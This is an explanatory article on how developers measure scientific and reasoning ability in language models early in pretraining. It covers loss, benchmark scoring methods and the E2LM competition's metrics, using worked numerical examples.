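# Measuring Scientific and Reasoning Ability in Language Models Early in Training

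## What does it mean to test a language model early in training?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, in which they run an enormous body of text through the network and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers (called parameters or weights) to raise the probability of the token that came next. Testing a model early means measuring its abilities during pretraining, or on a much smaller run that stands in for the real one, when the developers can still act on the result.

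Pretraining works by pushing down a number, the loss. On a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Developers average it over many tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 when it gives it one tenth. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so with 65,000 possible tokens its loss starts at about 11.1.

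*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail the full training sequence for two models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In a mid-training phase, the team then trained the models on 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a short phase on long documents. This produced a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, the specialised processors used to train these networks.

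During a run like that, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. Checkpoints let a team restart after a crash, and they let anyone who has them test the model as it was after 50 billion tokens, or 500 billion.

*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) defines the early phase of training as the first 200 billion tokens. It is the proposal for a competition on this subject that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, ran at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, and gave participants the checkpoints from the first 200 billion, a fifth of the run. The same 200 billion tokens would be about 3% of Olmo 3's pretraining, so the figure is a working convention rather than a natural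 boundary.

"Early" can also refer to a small trial done before the full training run. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide by the open-source AI company Hugging Face to how it built its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes two ways to run such a trial: train a model of the intended size on far fewer tokens, or train a smaller model instead. The computation needed is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. SmolLM3's full run covered 11 trillion tokens, so a trial of the same model on 100 billion tokens needed about one 110th of the computation. The company's standard trial, a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, needed several times less computation than that and finished in a day and a half on eight GPUs.

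### What developers decide from early tests

A single trial uses little compute, but the total can be large. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials for SmolLM3, and trials and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. *Signal and Noise*, a paper on what makes a benchmark reliable, describes making decisions from small experiments as a common part of building language models. The SmolLM3 cases are the clearest examples of these decisions.

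Hugging Face used early tests to choose its data mixture, which it considers by far the most influential choice apart from how fast a team can iterate. The team had two large collections of English web text. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, helped on science benchmarks, and DCLM, a broader collection, helped on commonsense ones. The team trained its 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at five ratios of the two, from 20/80 to 80/20, and found the best balance at 60/40 or 50/50. Following published advice, it also tried making code a quarter of the mixture, but scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, so it reduced code to 10%.

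Architecture choices can be tested the same way. Attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, stores several sets of vectors for every earlier token, and these take up memory when the trained model is in use. The usual design has one set per attention head, or 32 in this case. In the 1-billion-parameter trials, models with 4, 8 or 16 sets did about as well as those with 32, while models with 1 or 2 did clearly worse.

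Training settings are a little harder to judge early in training. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each update, and the team tried four values. At 0.05 the loss shot up almost immediately, and at 0.0001 the model learned steadily but slowly. Rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 gave similar, better results. But Hugging Face warns that the rate that works fastest in a short trial may not be the best for a long run. A sweep like this is useful for ruling out values that are far off.

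Early tests can also help a team decide whether to stop a run. SmolLM3's main run had gone smoothly for two days when, at around 1 trillion tokens, the team compared its checkpoints with those of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters. Although the new model was larger and had better data, it scored worse at the same point in training. Its loss was still falling and its benchmark scores were still rising, but too slowly. The team eventually traced the problem to a bug in the training program that made random starting weights identical where they should have differed, then fixed it and restarted. The reset and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of the main run, and the team would have wasted much more if nobody had tested a checkpoint until the end.

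### Why the loss curve is not enough

The loss is the obvious early test because the training program already records it, and it is enough for some decisions. Hugging Face says that the loss tracks benchmark scores well for many architecture choices, and the two agreed in the attention trials. One would expect this when the models being compared train on the same text, split into the same tokens.

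Training loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different text. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia's next token is easier to predict, but that doesn't make it more capable. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also changes the loss. If two models find a sentence equally predictable, with a total loss of 30, but one tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 12, their average losses per token are 3.0 and 2.5.

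One fix is to measure both models' loss on the same text, which neither has trained on. Developers call this validation loss. In an appendix to the competition proposal, Yagoubi and colleagues tracked it on several datasets for two models that had trained on different data. One had trained only on general web pages. The other had trained on a scientific mixture, half of which was educational web pages and the rest code, mathematical pages and other curated text.

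On FineWeb-Edu, which is similar to both models' training data, the two loss curves stayed close. They were hard to tell apart early in training, and the scientific mixture's advantage showed only later. On all the other datasets the gap was much wider, often wider than the entire fall in loss over the course of training, probably because the web-only model had hardly seen those kinds of text. So on text familiar to both models, loss did little to distinguish them early in training, when a developer would want to compare them. On the other datasets, it mostly reflected which model had trained on that kind of text.

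Each dataset also has its own typical range of loss, so a lower loss on one than on another does not indicate greater ability, and a small difference averaged over several datasets is hard to translate into anything a user would notice. The appendix makes only a single comparison between two mixtures and does not measure how well loss gaps predict benchmark gaps. Its warning is still fair, and Hugging Face has similarly found that a change affecting only mathematics or reasoning may not show up in the average loss, and that benchmark scores can keep improving after the loss has levelled off.

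### Two ways of scoring a base model

Developers therefore add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A base model has not learned to hold a conversation, so scoring has to rely on the probabilities it assigns to text and how it continues text.

The first method compares the probabilities of given answers, and the model writes nothing at all. One question in SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asks for the name of compounds that can accept electrons, and the candidates are "residues", "antioxidants", "oxygen" and "oxidants". The testing program feeds in the question followed by the word "Answer:", attaches each candidate in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens:

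log p(answer | question) = Σ log p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The candidate with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. In an invented example, the correct answer is "oxidants", two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The wrong answer, "oxygen", is one token with probability 0.08, so the model gets the question wrong on the plain total. Hugging Face divides each answer's log-probability by its number of characters, which gives −0.35 for "oxidants" and −0.42 for "oxygen", so the model gets the question right. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective on the competition by its organisers and winners, describes scoring by the plain sum. Two teams can therefore report different accuracies for the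 same model on the same questions.

The prompt can also list the options with letters, and the program then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This small change of format makes a large difference early in training.

The second method is to let the model write an answer and then check it. For example, the model might be asked, "Maria buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 5 eggs. How many are left?" It generates text token by token, often taking the most probable token each time, and a program looks for the final number. The model scores 1 if that number is 31 and 0 otherwise, even if the rest of its working is sound. For programming questions, the program runs the generated code against a set of tests. Developers call these generative tasks. They are closer to how people use a finished model, but Hugging Face finds them usually too hard to be useful in short trial runs, and left its mathematics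 and code benchmarks out of the 1-billion-parameter trials.

### Chance level and worked examples

A score should be compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. Chance is 25% on a test with four options, 50% on a test with two, and close to zero on a generative task. A score of 55% is therefore well above chance on a four-option test but only slightly above it on a two-option test. TII reports that small models often score around 25%, the chance level, on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge.

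A score slightly above chance is also weak evidence of learning. Hugging Face speeds up its trials by using only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. Guessing on 1,000 four-option questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that guesses will usually score between roughly 22% and 28%. A checkpoint that scores 27% may therefore have learned nothing.

Developers can help a base model by putting worked examples into the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. In a five-shot test, five questions with their answers come before the question being scored. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they give it a pattern to continue. After five short answers in the same form, a sixth is likely, whereas a base model given a bare question might produce another question or a paragraph of forum chat. The number of examples can change the score, so it should be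 kept fixed when comparing checkpoints.

### The benchmarks

The thirteen benchmarks below recur throughout work on early testing. For comparison, the last column gives the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Chance level | Olmo 3 base, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage that only makes sense as a whole | near 0% | 75.7 |
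| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible ending to a description of an everyday situation | 25% | 84.8 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to | 50% | 90.3 |
| PIQA | Pick the workable one of two ways to do a physical task | 50% | 85.6 |
| ARC-Easy | Grade-school science questions, the easier part of the ARC set | about 25% | 94.7 (ARC) |
| SciQ | Science exam questions, often with a supporting passage | 25% | 95.5 |
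| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 71 to 84, by subject group |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU, with up to ten options | about 10% | 49.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, written to resist a web search | 25% | not in the base-model suite |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems; the model writes the solution | near 0% | 80.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems; the model writes the solution | near 0% | 43.8 |
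| HumanEval | Write a Python function from its description (164 problems) | near 0% | 65.8 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs for basic tasks | near 0% | 59.6 |

Yagoubi and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in 82% of SciQ prompts, because the supporting passage contained it. One example is the question about electron-accepting compounds, where the answer, "oxidants", appears in bold in the passage. A model can do well on such questions by copying, even if it knows very little chemistry.

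The scores in the last column come from a model near the end of a 5.5-trillion-token run, and researchers built most of these benchmarks to distinguish between finished models. Ettinger and colleagues consider each benchmark useful only within a certain range of model size and training. Below that range, models score at chance, as small models do on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and above it, scores cluster near the maximum that errors in the answer key allow.

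## How can one tell whether a test is informative early?

Each benchmark works only within a certain range of model size and training, so developers need to check whether a test is within its range for their early checkpoints. Nobody has an independent measure of what a model can do after 50 billion tokens to compare the test with, so researchers look for patterns that a good test should produce. Scores should be clearly above chance and rise with training, and differences between models should be larger than random variation and persist as training continues.

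The choice of test can reverse a decision about which model is better. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training text. One setup counted right answers in the completion format, which shows no options and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. The other listed the options with letters and recorded the probability of the correct letter. The setups also averaged the tasks differently. At the end of training, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the setups agreed on 3 of the 15 pairs and disagreed on 12. The model that came first under one setup came last under the other.

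According to Qian and colleagues, the teams behind the DCLM and FineWeb text collections first used such criteria informally, to choose tasks for comparing training data. In 2024 Hynek Kydlíček and colleagues turned them into four formal measures for FineTasks, a project that searched more than 200 multilingual tasks for usable ones. The measures are monotonicity, non-randomness, ranking consistency and signal-to-noise ratio. The E2LM competition uses its own versions of some of them, as do Qian and colleagues.

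### The models behind the E2LM scores

To judge the tests that participants submitted, the E2LM organisers trained a deep model with 32 layers and a wide model with 16 layers at each of three sizes. The wide model represents each token with more numbers in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, it uses 2,048 and the deep model uses 1,536. The organisers wanted two distinguishable models of each size and were not testing which design is better.

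The science-rich mixture was 50% FineWeb-Edu, 21.6% code from The Stack, 18.9% mathematical web pages and 9.5% text from TxT360, a curated collection, excluding its general web pages. The web-only model trained on a random sample of FineWeb, an ordinary web collection. Yagoubi and colleagues give the web-only model's size as 1 billion parameters when defining the score that depends on it, but as 0.5 billion elsewhere.

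According to the E2LM Competition's *Evaluation Metric* page, participants could compute only one of the three scores themselves. The organisers hid the web-only model and all checkpoints after 200 billion tokens, so that nobody could tailor a test to them.

### A smooth, rising curve

The score that participants could compute is signal quality, and it has two halves. Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between training time and test score. To compute it, number the n checkpoints in order, rank their scores from lowest to highest, and let d be the difference between a checkpoint's number and its rank:

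monotonicity = max(0, 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)))

A test whose score goes up at every checkpoint gets 1, and a test with no trend gets about 0. The organisers replace negative values with 0.

The other half, autocorrelation, is high when each score resembles the scores shortly before it. For each lag ℓ, the program correlates the series with a copy of itself shifted by ℓ checkpoints, where x̄ is the mean score and the sums run from i = 1 to n − ℓ:

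ρ(ℓ) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ₊ℓ − x̄) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (xᵢ₊ℓ − x̄)²)

The organisers average the absolute values of ρ over all lags up to a quarter of the number of checkpoints. Signal quality is the mean of monotonicity and this average.

Here are invented scores, in percent, for one model on two four-option tests:

| Billion tokens | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 26 | 29 | 28 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
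| Test B | 25 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 24 | 26 |

On test A, only the checkpoints at 60 and 90 billion tokens are out of order, each by one place, so Σ d² = 2 and monotonicity is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. With six checkpoints, the only lag is 1. The mean is 31, and the deviations are −5, −2, −3, 1, 3 and 6. The products of consecutive deviations sum to 34, and the denominator is √(48 × 59) = 53.2, so the autocorrelation is 0.64. Signal quality is (0.94 + 0.64)/2 = 0.79.

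In test B, the model is guessing, so the test's monotonicity is correctly near zero, at 0.03. But the scores happen to alternate up and down, which gives an autocorrelation of −0.88, and the formula takes the absolute value. Signal quality is therefore 0.46, which looks fairly high even though the test shows nothing. A model that got steadily worse would also receive credit for autocorrelation. If test A's scores came in reverse order, monotonicity would be 0 but signal quality would still be 0.32.

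This flaw matters less with more checkpoints, because random scores rarely alternate so neatly for long. With 100 checkpoints of pure noise, the average absolute correlation would be only about 0.1. The lowest signal quality in the organisers' table is 0.116, for a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles (MuSR), so noise did not raise scores much in practice. When applying the formula to only a handful of checkpoints, it is safer to keep the sign of the correlation.

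A bigger limitation is that neither half of signal quality depends on the size of the improvement. A curve that rises in even steps from 25.1% to 25.6% has the same signal quality as one that rises in even steps from 25% to 75%.

A smooth rise in a model's score does not show what the model is learning. HellaSwag, a commonsense test, has the highest signal quality in the organisers' table, at 0.992. Models learn to write fluent English early, and a science test can end up measuring this fluency. If a question begins "What are the" and only one of the four answers is plural, a model that has learned some grammar but no biology will tend to prefer that answer, and its score will rise smoothly as its grammar improves. *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, one of the winning entries, starts from the hypothesis that models become fluent quickly, and its metric is meant to separate scientific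 truth from text that merely reads well.

### Differences larger than the noise

Non-randomness deals with the size of the improvement. Qian and colleagues compute it as

non-randomness = (best final score − chance level) / noise

where the noise is the standard deviation of a model's last five checkpoints, averaged over the models. On test A, the only model ends at 37%, chance is 25%, and the last five scores (29, 28, 32, 34 and 37) have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Non-randomness is 12/3.7 = 3.3.

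Most of that 3.7 comes from the model improving, though, not from noise. The five scores scatter around a fitted straight line by only about 1.4 points, and using that figure gives a non-randomness of about 9. Counting improvement as noise is a problem early in training, when scores may be rising quickly. Qian and colleagues had 11 checkpoints per model, spread from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens, so the last five covered a good part of the run. A test on which models learn fast could therefore be mistaken for a noisy one.

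Choosing the best of several prompts also distorts the measure. Qian and colleagues gave models the same questions with several different prompts and either averaged the results or kept the best one. Keeping the best produced higher non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. Part of this apparent gain is an artefact, because the best of several scores is higher than their average even for a model that is guessing, and the formula still subtracts the chance level of a single prompt. At the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, the best prompt already scored 3.0 points above the average of the prompts.

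A test can also be far above chance and still fail to distinguish one model from another. *Signal and Noise* addresses this with a ratio of two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across different models

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last n checkpoints of one model

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. The models should have had similar amounts of training compute, and if each model has its own noise figure, the ratio uses their mean. Dividing by the mean lets one compare an accuracy with a quantity in other units.

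Suppose that two more models finish test A at 34% and 31%. The signal is (37 − 31)/34 = 0.18. Taking the last five checkpoints of the first model as before, the noise is 3.7/32 = 0.11, and the ratio is about 1.5. This is poor, because random variation alone would on average put the best and worst of three equally good models 1.7 standard deviations apart. If one measures the noise around the fitted line instead, the ratio is about 4, and the differences between the models begin to look real.

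The ratio needed to show that models differ depends on how many are compared. Among 25 equally good models, noise alone produces an expected gap of about 3.9 standard deviations between the best and worst scores, so a ratio of 4 would be no evidence of a real difference. The measure also uses only the two most extreme models, so one very bad training corpus can produce a high ratio even when the test cannot distinguish the other 24.

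The noise measure has better support. Variation between neighbouring checkpoints is easy to measure, but developers also care about variation between whole training runs. Runs can differ because of their random starting weights or the order of their training data. *Signal and Noise*, from the Allen Institute for AI, reports an experiment with 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, variation over the last few checkpoints closely tracked variation due to starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86). R² is the share of the differences in one quantity that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. A developer can therefore estimate the noise between runs from a single run. The noise can be substantial. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, the scores of 1-billion-parameter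 models varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints.

### An order that lasts

Developers use early tests mostly to choose between options, so the most direct criterion is whether the choice would have been right. *Signal and Noise* measures this with decision accuracy. A developer trains small models on several corpora and ranks them with a benchmark B, then trains large models on the same corpora and ranks those. For two corpora a and b, write s for the small models and m for the large ones:

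decision accuracy = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ [sign(B(s_a) − B(s_b)) = sign(B(m_a) − B(m_b))]

Decision accuracy is the fraction of pairs that the small and large models put in the same order. For instance, suppose small models trained on corpora X, Y and Z score 30, 33 and 35, and the large ones score 52, 51 and 58. Only the order of X and Y has flipped, so decision accuracy is 2/3. Ordering each pair at random would give about one half. Without ties, decision accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation.

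Calculating decision accuracy requires training the large models, which is the expense the small ones were supposed to save. The signal-to-noise ratio needs only the small models, so the Allen Institute team tested whether it could serve as a substitute. They took models that an earlier project had trained on 25 different corpora (300 pairs), ranked the corpora using the models with 60 million to 750 million parameters, and compared the result with the ranking by 1-billion-parameter models.

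Across a standard set of question-answering benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at R = 0.791, but neither signal nor noise alone correlated with it. On HellaSwag, for example, a model's score hardly varies between checkpoints, but models trained on different corpora also score close together, so low noise is not enough to rank them. On ARC-Challenge, models trained on different corpora score far apart, but each model's score varies a lot between checkpoints.

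An R of 0.791 corresponds to an R² of 0.63, so more than a third of the variation between benchmarks remains unexplained. The figure may also be slightly inflated, because the team considered 20 other ways of measuring spread and kept the one whose ratio correlated best with decision accuracy, although they report that many of the others gave similar results. Predicting a 1-billion-parameter ranking from a 750-million-parameter one is also a small extrapolation compared with predicting results for a finished 32-billion-parameter model.

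The E2LM competition measures whether the model that scores higher early in training still scores higher later. For each model size, the organisers separately average the deep model's and the wide model's scores between 100 and 200 billion tokens and note which average is higher. Ranking consistency is the share of later checkpoints, up to 1 trillion tokens, at which the same model is ahead, averaged over the three sizes.

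When only two models are compared, a test that ranked them at random would agree with its own early ranking about half the time, so the effective minimum score is 0.5, not 0. On MMLU-var, a completion-format version of MMLU, the 0.5-billion and 3-billion pairs each scored a perfect 1.0, and the 1-billion pair scored 0.5106, which is what 24 agreements in 47 checkpoints would give. The average of 0.837 suggests fairly good consistency at every size, but the early order of the 1-billion pair was no more useful than chance. Those two models may be about equally good at MMLU-var, in which case no test could rank them reliably, but the score alone cannot distinguish this from a bad test.

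Ties can also inflate a test's ranking consistency. At each checkpoint the program records 1 if the deep model is ahead and 0 otherwise, including when the models tie. If both models score zero on a mathematics test at every checkpoint, the recorded order never changes, so the test gets a ranking consistency of 1. GSM8K, on which small models do badly, has the second-highest ranking consistency in the organisers' table, at 0.915. The published scores do not show how much of that consistency came from ties. Leaving ties out or counting them as half would be a simple repair.

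Qian and colleagues avoid the two-model problem by ranking all the models in a language at once, six or seven at a time. They skip the first half of training, where rankings are very unstable, and average Kendall's τ between each checkpoint's ranking and the next one's. This measures whether a ranking is stable from one checkpoint to the next, not whether it lasts. Six models could completely reverse their order through 15 swaps of adjacently ranked models, and if one swap happened at each checkpoint, every τ in the average would still be a high 0.87. Comparing the early ranking directly with the final one is a better test for a developer who wants to know how a run will end.

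### A gap between science data and web data

None of these criteria refers to science. A test of English grammar could satisfy all of them. To exclude such tests, the E2LM organisers added a third score, scientific compliance, which compares the model trained on the science-rich mixture with the one trained on web text alone:

compliance = max(0, average over checkpoints of (science model's score − web model's score))

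Science-rich text should help on a science test and make little difference on a commonsense one. HellaSwag, on which the two models do about equally well, gets 0. MMLU-var gets 0.384 and ARC-Easy gets 0.394.

The compliance score directly measures how much a model benefits from having seen certain kinds of text. About 40% of the science-rich mixture was code and mathematical pages, so a test of whether a model can close brackets in Python might score very well. The organisers' table shows signs of this. IFEval, a test of following instructions, gets 0.353, which is higher than SciQ's 0.316, while GPQA, which is plainly a science test, gets 0.049, and MMLU-Pro gets 0. Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the low values to noise, because a test that is too hard for both models cannot distinguish them. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a low compliance score is not evidence that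 a test lacks scientific content.

The compliance values are also puzzling. If the scores in the formula are accuracies between 0 and 1, a compliance of 0.4 is an average gap of 40 percentage points. Standard MMLU, with the options listed, gets 0.400. The web-only model could hardly have averaged far below the chance level of 25%, so the science model would have had to average about 65%, yet small models tend to stay near chance on this test. MATH gets 0.494, which would mean that a small model averaged at least 49% across its checkpoints, more than the finished Olmo 3 base model's 43.8%.

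The organisers must therefore have rescaled the scores somehow. They describe the compliance score as a normalised gap, but their printed formula includes no normalisation, and TII's retrospective repeats the same formula. The competition's public materials do not explain the discrepancy. The E2LM Competition's *Starter kit* page describes the scoring notebook as an explanation of the signal score, and participants could not calculate compliance themselves.

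The organisers may have divided each gap by the range of scores on that test, though this is a guess. A gap of 2 points on a test where all scores lie within 5 points of each other would then become 0.4, which would explain how standard MMLU could reach that value while staying close to chance. Until someone publishes the calculation, it is safest to treat compliance as a rough yes-or-no indicator and not to read a difference like that between 0.38 and 0.42 as a difference in scientific content.

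The organisers also checked the questions themselves, separately from the scores. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label whether each question needed subject knowledge, and a test passed automatically if more than 80% of its questions needed it. Human experts reviewed the other tests. The share of questions needing subject knowledge was 100% for MMLU, 93% for ARC-Easy, 87% for SciQ and 10% for HellaSwag. This check does not depend on what any model was trained on. However, it counts a broad range of subjects as scientific, including marketing, theology and literary theory. It also cannot show whether a model needs the knowledge to find the answer, so SciQ passes even though most of its prompts contain the answer.

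### Adding the scores up

The competition's total is a weighted sum:

total = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × compliance

For MMLU-var, the organisers first average signal quality over one model of each size: 0.9354 for the 0.5-billion model, 0.9814 for the 1-billion model and 0.9601 for the 3-billion model, which makes 0.959. Ranking consistency is 0.837 and compliance 0.384, so

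total = 0.5 × 0.959 + 0.1 × 0.837 + 0.4 × 0.384 = 0.480 + 0.084 + 0.154 = 0.717

(the three rounded terms add up to 0.718). One sentence in the same appendix gives the weights as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which would make the total 0.705, but the organisers calculated it with the weights above. In TII's retrospective, a table by one of the winning teams lists the same benchmark with identical signal quality and ranking consistency but a compliance of 0.419, for a total of 0.731. The difference of 0.014 comes entirely from the compliance score, whose calculation is unclear, so small gaps between competition entries mean little.

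The weights also determine which benchmark scores higher. HellaSwag beats MMLU-var on signal quality and ranking consistency, and would lead 0.590 to 0.563 on those two parts alone. MMLU-var scores higher overall only because of its compliance score. The organisers intended this, since they wanted tests of science, but it means that the least transparent part of the formula determines the outcome.

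Ranking consistency is the part closest to what a developer wants to know, but it counts for only a tenth of the total. The low weight is defensible because ranking consistency is measured on only three pairs of models. A developer with about two dozen small runs on different corpora has hundreds of pairs to compare, and could reasonably make agreement between early and final rankings the main criterion, using smoothness only to discard tests that are plainly noise.

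## Which abilities can be measured early?

During the first 200 billion tokens of training, a developer can usually follow a small model's progress in everyday language, school science and simple factual recall. Tests of mathematics and graduate-level science mostly produce noise when a program marks each answer right or wrong, and code tests are only slightly better. This ranking has exceptions and depends on the developer's purpose, because a test can track one model's progress smoothly and still distinguish poorly between two models.

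The table below shows two measures. The first is signal quality, the E2LM score for a smooth and rising curve, which Yagoubi and colleagues computed for 24 existing benchmarks using their models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. None of those benchmarks asks the model to write code, so the second column comes from *Signal and Noise*, which reports signal-to-noise ratios for 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens from one of 25 corpora. Of the benchmarks not yet described, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, SQuAD asks for a phrase from a passage, and TriviaQA asks quiz questions that the model answers in a few words.

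| Domain | Benchmark | Signal quality (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) | Signal-to-noise ratio (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language and commonsense | HellaSwag | 0.992 | 11.8 |
| General language and commonsense | LAMBADA | 0.894 | – |
| General language and commonsense | PIQA | 0.842 | 4.2 |
| General language and commonsense | WinoGrande | 0.590 | 4.6 |
| Reading a passage | SQuAD | – | 23.8 |
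| Reading a passage | BoolQ | 0.327 | 1.5 |
| Quiz facts | TriviaQA | – | 27.9 |
| School science | SciQ | 0.846 | – |
| School science | ARC-Easy | 0.832 | 21.0 |
| Academic knowledge | MMLU, completion format | 0.959 | 9.8 |
| Academic knowledge | MMLU, options listed | 0.285 | – |
| Academic knowledge | GPQA | 0.227 | – |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 0.655 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.266 | 1.9 |
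| Code | HumanEval | – | 6.1 |
| Code | MBPP | – | 2.0 |

The columns describe different models, so it makes sense to compare only rows within the same column. The models in the first column trained on the science-rich mixture, which probably improves their results in the science rows. The Allen Institute team tested its small models on MMLU in both formats and did not say which format the ratio of 9.8 belongs to. It is almost certainly the completion format, because that score ranked 89% of corpus pairs in the same order for 150-million-parameter models as for 1-billion-parameter models, which would be very unlikely if the models scored at chance.

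### Exceptions in both columns

The first column broadly supports the usual view that commonsense comes first and hard mathematics and science come last. But WinoGrande gets only 0.590, less than the mathematics test GSM8K, and BoolQ gets 0.327. Yagoubi and colleagues name both WinoGrande and HellaSwag as tests that give a meaningful signal early, but their figures support this much better for HellaSwag. Other language tests do worse. ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, gets between 0.148 and 0.296 in its three versions. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, gets about 0.2 under both of its scoring rules. HellaSwag, LAMBADA and PIQA are easy to measure early, but a developer should not assume the same of other commonsense and language tests.

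GSM8K's signal quality of 0.655 is an exception in the other direction. Signal quality ignores the size of an improvement, so a model that rises slowly from zero to a few percent can score fairly well. GSM8K's ratio in the second column is the lowest in the table.

In that column, ARC-Easy, a science test, also has a higher ratio (21.0) than the commonsense tests, such as HellaSwag (11.8) and PIQA (4.2). Noise alone could produce a ratio of about 3.9. PIQA and WinoGrande are barely above that level, and GSM8K, MATH, MBPP and BoolQ are well below it. A ratio of 1 or 2 is lower than even identical models should give, which suggests that the formula overstates the noise in those rows. Either way, those rows provide no evidence that the tests can distinguish the 25 corpora. HumanEval's ratio of 6.1 is above the noise level, although a single corpus with unusually much or little code might account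 for it.

TriviaQA and SQuAD, which require the model to write its answer, have the highest ratios, so some generative tasks can be useful early in training. A quiz answer is only a word or two long, whereas a mathematics solution has many steps that can go wrong. But a high ratio does not guarantee a reliable ranking. ARC-Easy scores from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted how 1-billion-parameter models would rank 93.0% of the pairs of corpora. The figure was 68.3% for TriviaQA, 59.7% for SQuAD, and 49.7% for WinoGrande, which is about chance.

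### Why general language and commonsense respond first

The best early tests are similar to next-token prediction, which is what a base model does throughout pretraining. LAMBADA is the clearest example. The model has to supply the last word of a passage without answer options, so guessing scores close to zero, as it does on a mathematics problem. LAMBADA's signal quality is still 0.894, so a low chance level does not by itself make a test unusable early in training. How closely the task resembles next-token prediction seems to matter more.

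HellaSwag similarly tests whether a model can pick the plausible ending to a short description. For example, after "A woman fills a kettle and switches it on," one ending has her pouring the water over a tea bag, and another has her folding the kettle and putting it in a drawer. Any general improvement in predicting text directly helps the model choose correctly. The knowledge required is also common. Ordinary web pages often mention kettles, while a fact about the electron affinity of fluorine may appear on only a handful of pages in 100 billion tokens.

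A better sense of fluent English does not help much on WinoGrande. In the invented example "Priya lent Maria her bicycle because ___ had missed the bus," both names make a fluent sentence, so the model has to work out who needed the bicycle. Fluency is also little help on BoolQ, since "yes" and "no" are both ordinary answers. If a model's bias toward "yes" shifts slightly between two checkpoints, many of its answers can flip. This would explain why BoolQ scores are so unstable. *Signal and Noise* reports a relative variation of 2.4% for BoolQ and 0.5% for HellaSwag over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

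Having more questions also helps. One changed answer moves the score by 0.01 percentage points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and by 0.6 points on HumanEval, which has 164. When the Allen Institute team drew random subsets of several benchmarks, decision accuracy improved on all of them up to about 1,000 questions, and some gained little after that. Size is only part of the explanation, since 1,000 ARC-Easy questions had a higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has about 14,000.

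### What commonsense tests miss

Because these tests are so close to ordinary prediction, they are also limited in what they can reveal. Yagoubi and colleagues compared their web-only model with one trained on the science-rich mixture. The two models scored similarly on HellaSwag throughout training, but the science-rich model did clearly better on MMLU-var. A developer who used only HellaSwag to choose between the two mixtures would have missed this difference.

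The organisers' compliance scores show the same pattern on other tests. LAMBADA and RACE (reading questions from English exams) score 0, as HellaSwag does. PIQA scores 0.013 and WinoGrande 0.022, while the science tests score almost 0.4. The units are unclear, but rescaling is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Negative gaps count as 0, so a score of 0 can also mean that the web-only model did better.

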